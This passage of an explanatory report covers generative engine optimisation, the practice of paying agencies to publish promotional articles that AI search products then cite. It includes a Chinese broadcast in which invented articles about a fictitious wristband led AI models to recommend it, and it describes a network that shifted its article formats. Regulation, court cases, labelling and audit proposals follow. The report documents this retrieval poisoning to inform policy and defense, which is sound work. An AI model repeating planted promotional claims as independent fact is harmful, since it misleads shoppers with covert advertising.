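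### The Apollo-9 wristband

In China, the issue reached a national audience on 15 March 2026, during the annual consumer-rights broadcast by the state-owned China Media Group. Its reporters had made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and a needle-free blood-sugar monitor. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that they uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to a service called Liqing GEO. Two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours, though Caixin Global (2026) reports that it took days.

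The result is striking because the questions were about smart wearables in general, a subject with many real products and reviews. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an invented keyboard that faced similar competition was much less successful than an invented scientific concept. But the broadcast was a demonstration, not a controlled test, and neither report gives the number of attempts or the questions that failed.

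CGTN (2026), part of the same media group, reported that payment could make "almost any product" appear prominently. The paid network that Tang and colleagues studied was less reliable, and in some product categories its clients rarely appeared in answers.

ByteDance responded to the broadcast by saying such services did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. A month later, Doubao cited and repeated Liu and colleagues' planted claims. Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. That may be true, but a planted article can change an answer through search without changing the model.

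### China's advertising law and AI campaign

Cheng reported that China had no specific regulation of GEO services at the time. However, Article 14 of the country's Advertising Law requires advertisers to make their advertisements recognisable as advertising, and official guidance from 2024 extends this duty to unlabelled promotional content online. Tang and colleagues point out that, under this standard, an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even if everything in it is accurate.

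On 30 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI. It was to last four months and was the second such campaign in two years, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). Its targets included low-grade AI content, which the government website gov.cn calls "digital swill". An English text from GMT8 Press lists malicious GEO marketing as a form of "AI data poisoning", alongside tampering with training data and forging authoritative data. The regulator repeated this description of GEO in a bulletin on 2 September.

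Chinese authorities removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). These totals also cover violence, impersonation and content that endangers children, so they don't show how much of this action concerned GEO.

Tang and colleagues' data suggest that the network adapted. The number of its Bilibili accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the March broadcast. The campaign promoting the bicycle brand as "king" relied mainly on rankings until August, but in early September 71 of its 80 articles took other forms. Many of these criticised rankings or AI answers as misleading and then offered the brand's "real" standing. The switch coincided with the regulator's bulletin, but the researchers could not establish a connection. AI search products were still citing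 the network's pages in October.

Articles about this one brand came from 188 accounts, so removing them one by one would be slow. Tang and colleagues recommend that regulators pursue the agencies and groups of accounts that publish at scale. Song Xiangqing, a Chinese trade-association official quoted by Cheng, suggested an approved list of trustworthy sources. Such a list would have the same gaps as other lists of reputable domains.

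### Whom American, European and British law binds

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects people who endorse a product to disclose payments and free products that could affect how much readers trust the endorsement. A 2024 FTC rule also bans fake consumer reviews. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contain comparable bans. The table shows the duties most relevant to AI search.

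| Law | Seller | Site hosting reviews | AI search product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC rule | Must not buy fake reviews or present a review site it controls as independent | Exempt if it merely hosts reviews | No specific duty |
| EU directive | Must not hide payment for editorial coverage or commission false reviews | Must say whether and how it checks that reviews come from real customers | Must disclose paid places in search results, if its answers count as results |
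| UK act | Must not commission fake reviews or hide that a review was paid for | Must take reasonable steps against fake reviews | May share the host's duty if it publishes information derived from reviews |

These laws apply most clearly to the seller. A purifier company that secretly pays a Reddit user to pose as a satisfied owner would probably break the rules in all three places. Shopify's rankings are harder to challenge because they appear on Shopify's own blog, where readers can see who wrote them. An AI answer can leave out who wrote a ranking even when the seller has hidden nothing.

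The EU's rule on paid search results concerns payment for a better place in the results, so it does not close this gap. A GEO client normally pays an agency to publish articles instead, and the company behind the AI product may receive no money and not know about the deal.

The FTC's guide to native advertising, which is advertising that resembles ordinary articles, is more relevant to AI search answers. It tells advertisers to keep the disclosure attached when their content reappears elsewhere, including in unpaid search results. A seller could put "Sponsored" in the page's title, which usually reaches the model, but the model might still leave the word out of its answer.

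### Court cases about false answers

Courts have considered false AI answers mainly in disputes over reputation. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The court found that the journalist had not believed the claim, and took account of OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

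Two German regional courts ruled on AI answers that September. The court in Hamburg barred xAI from repeating a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court in Frankfurt refused to ban an AI overview about a surgical procedure because it did not consider the overview false when read as a whole. However, it accepted that a false overview could in principle be an abuse of Google's market power.

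In the Walters case, ChatGPT had made up the accusation. The legal question is different when an AI answer accurately repeats a false claim from a web page. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it is disputed whether this protection covers an answer that a company's own model writes from those posts. Defamation law also offers little help to a shopper who buys a noisy purifier because an AI product repeated the seller's false noise figure, since the figure harms nobody's reputation.

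### Labels that depend on the seller's honesty

Wen and colleagues propose labels for AI answers that would appear only when the model used a page with a clear commercial marker, or cited one for an important claim. Because a label could make readers distrust accurate information, they recommend adding that a commercial connection doesn't mean a claim is wrong. Companies would first test the wording in controlled experiments. Wen and colleagues also want regulators to extend FTC-style disclosure rules to AI answers.

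The main objection is that the operator of an AI product often can't know whether someone paid for a page. Even Tang and colleagues could be certain of payment only for the two articles they had ordered themselves. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that any labelling system will miss some paid pages and wrongly flag some independent ones. They accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, which protects honest publishers from a wrong label but leaves most covert promotion unlabelled.

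A label based on publishers' own markings could also encourage people to hide commercial ties, since it would flag HouseFresh's honest reviews but miss a secretly paid forum post. Wen and colleagues propose penalties for covert promotion to reverse this incentive, but companies could apply them only to the promotion they detect.

They also propose showing readers more of the selection process. A "Why this answer" panel would link claims to the retrieved passages, and a separate control would show evidence from another search. Neither feature requires anyone to establish who paid. A reader who saw the same noise figure on five purifier pages, and then a different result from a laboratory, would have reason to doubt the pages' figure.

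For outside audits, the researchers suggest running a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks and then checking weekly. They estimate that this costs about $50–300, although their table goes up to $975 for 30,000 queries with GPT-5.4 writing the answers.

Audits need several versions of each question. Wen and colleagues slightly reworded 30 questions and compared the cited domains. The set of domains changed for every question with all three Gemini models, for 83% of questions with GPT-5.4 and for 13% with the older GPT-4o. Some of this variation might have occurred without rewording, since AI search products often cite different pages when someone repeats a question.

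Such an audit could show that a brand's citations had suddenly increased, but not whether the brand had paid for them. Tang and colleagues recommend that auditors also trace who produced the cited pages. Unlike researchers or AI companies, regulators can demand a GEO agency's contracts and payment records.
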